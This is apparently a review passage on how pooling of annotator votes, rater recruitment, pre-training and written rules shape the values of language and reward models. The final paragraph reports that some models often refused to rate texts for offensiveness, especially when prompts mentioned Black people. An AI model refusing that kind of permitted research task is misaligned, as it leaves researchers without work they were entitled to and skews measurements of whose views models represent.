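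The researchers gave six models the same texts in the same order and changed only the labels, using either one annotator's or the majority's. To measure the models' prior beliefs, they also ran prompts with texts and labels paired at random. Five annotators had labeled moral concerns in Reddit comments, and six annotators had labeled emotions.

Models reproduced the majority's labels less well than most individuals' labels. The majority's labels ranked at the 22nd percentile of each model's scores on average. Models could also pick up one person's habits. One annotator marked "authority" whenever a text mentioned an authority figure, and showing models that person's labels improved their predictions of this label in 11 of 12 tests.

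But inconsistent majority labels explain only part of the problem. A small model fine-tuned on majority labels predicted them much better than any of the language models did, so the labels contained a learnable pattern. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that other causes, such as task complexity, also matter a great deal.

The same study found that pooling doesn't always leave a model closest to the majority. The models tended to agree more with annotators who agreed less with the majority, and they often gained more from seeing those annotators' labels. This pattern appeared in 17 of 24 comparisons but was statistically significant in only six, and results were mixed when the prompts included written reasoning. The study had 11 annotators and at most 100 test examples per group, so it shows that a minority view can survive in a model but not how often this happens.

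### Whose judgments models match

Early research on whose views models reflect was mostly about politics. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, which compares models' answers with those of American survey respondents. They found that base models leaned right and moved left after fine-tuning, according to a summary by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*.

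Fulay and colleagues tested whether reward models might contribute to that shift. They had a language model write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three existing reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the difference was greater in larger models. The models also had different training data, so size may not explain the trend.

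In a second, better-controlled experiment, the researchers trained reward models of three sizes from one family to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts. The models leaned left in 11 of 12 cases, and larger ones usually leaned further. This training used no votes on contested questions, so pooled opinions can't be the only source of a political lean. Removing the few political items from the data didn't eliminate the lean, and its cause remains unknown. One possibility is that some partisan statements, for example on climate change, are more accurate than their counterparts. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

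Later studies looked beyond party politics. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares seven reward models with people's views using OpinionQA and three other datasets. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails. The models' ratings were generally closer to the average ratings of White Americans than to those of Black or Asian Americans. Most models' politeness ratings were also slightly closer to women's than to men's, and in the two families with more than one size, this gap was wider for the larger model.

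Sample size may partly explain the racial difference. Suppose six White annotators and one Black annotator rate an email, and individual ratings within each group vary by one point. A model that knew both groups' true averages would typically miss the White annotators' average by 0.33 points and the Black annotator's rating by 0.80. The analysis accounted for differences between texts but not for how many people each average included. Black and Asian annotators' average ratings did vary more, as smaller samples would predict, but their overall level also differed from White annotators', so the groups may really have disagreed.

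Telling the models whose opinion to predict wasn't a reliable fix. It brought some models closer to Asian annotators' ratings of offensiveness, but it made both GPT models worse at predicting Black annotators' ratings of politeness.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asked 11 models what share of people would agree with each of 400 everyday rules of conduct, and compared their answers with those of 100 Americans. Nine models came closest to people aged 18 to 29 and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year and the other three to those earning under $30,000. With only 100 people divided into so many groups, these rankings could easily change with a new sample.

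The same study tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, and the benefit of size depended on how the prompt was written. When the prompt explained the answer options in a table, the models' average distance from people's most common answer fell from 1.29 steps on a five-step scale at 8 billion parameters to 0.56 at 70 billion, and was 0.55 at 405 billion. With a plain prompt, the distances were 0.79, 0.83 and 0.63.

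### Values that come from pre-training

A reward model starts as a language model, so it may have values before it is trained on any votes. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as an answer. Two of the models had the same developer and the same preference data, but the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom", and the one built on Gemma to versions of "Love".

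Models built on Llama generally gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. Llama and Gemma already differed in this way before any post-training.

To test whether preference data could remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed as they added data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's models still differed after more than 630,000, though that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the original model.

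More preference data moves a model's values away from those it absorbed in pre-training and towards those of the annotators. Whether this is an improvement depends on who the annotators are and how the developer combines their votes.

Larger models appeared to differ more. The researchers compared the probabilities p and q that two language models gave to a word, using the score

½(p + q) × ln(q/p)

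In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. But the score also rises when models become more certain. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 50%, the score is 0.63. At 9% and 90%, Llama is still ten times as likely to say "Freedom", but the score is 1.14. Since post-training tends to concentrate a model's answers, the trend may partly reflect larger models being more decisive rather than having values that are further apart.

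### Who rates, and how the votes are combined

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separately varied whom they recruited as raters and how they pooled the ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings.

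To test how the choice of raters affects a model, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of ratings from two groups at a time and kept every rating. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. White participants' ratings gave a 4.7-point advantage over Black participants' on the same quality, and women's ratings gave a 3.4-point advantage over men's on toxicity. A higher score isn't necessarily better, because any measure of emotional awareness reflects someone's idea of it.

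One study tested pooling by using everyone's toxicity ratings and changing only how it combined them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking a majority vote. But it also gave the models about three times as many training examples (5,475 instead of roughly 1,761), which may account for some of the benefit. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented minority views any better.

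The study reports effects by gender, age, politics and ethnicity, so it provides little evidence about differences between countries. Ali and colleagues cite a separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries, which found that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than people did. That comparison can't show whether pooling, recruitment or pre-training caused the lower variation.

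The table lists the studies that come closest to isolating each influence.

| Influence | What the researchers changed | What they kept the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The starting model (Christian and colleagues) | Preference data and training settings |
| Recruitment | The group whose ratings they used (Ali and colleagues) | Number of ratings, all of them kept |
| Pooling | Majority or soft labels (Muhumuza and colleagues) | Posts, annotators and number of examples |
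| Developers' written rules | Not varied in any of these studies | |

Written rules can affect a model's values without any vote. In Constitutional AI, for instance, developers write principles and train the model to follow them. Ali and colleagues point out that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement.

Such rules can also distort comparisons with human raters. Sun and colleagues found that some models often refused to rate texts for offensiveness, especially when the prompt mentioned Black people. They suspect that safety measures also made newer models less sensitive to information about whose opinion to predict. So a model may fail to match Black annotators' ratings because its developer discouraged it from answering such questions, even if the training data represented those annotators well.
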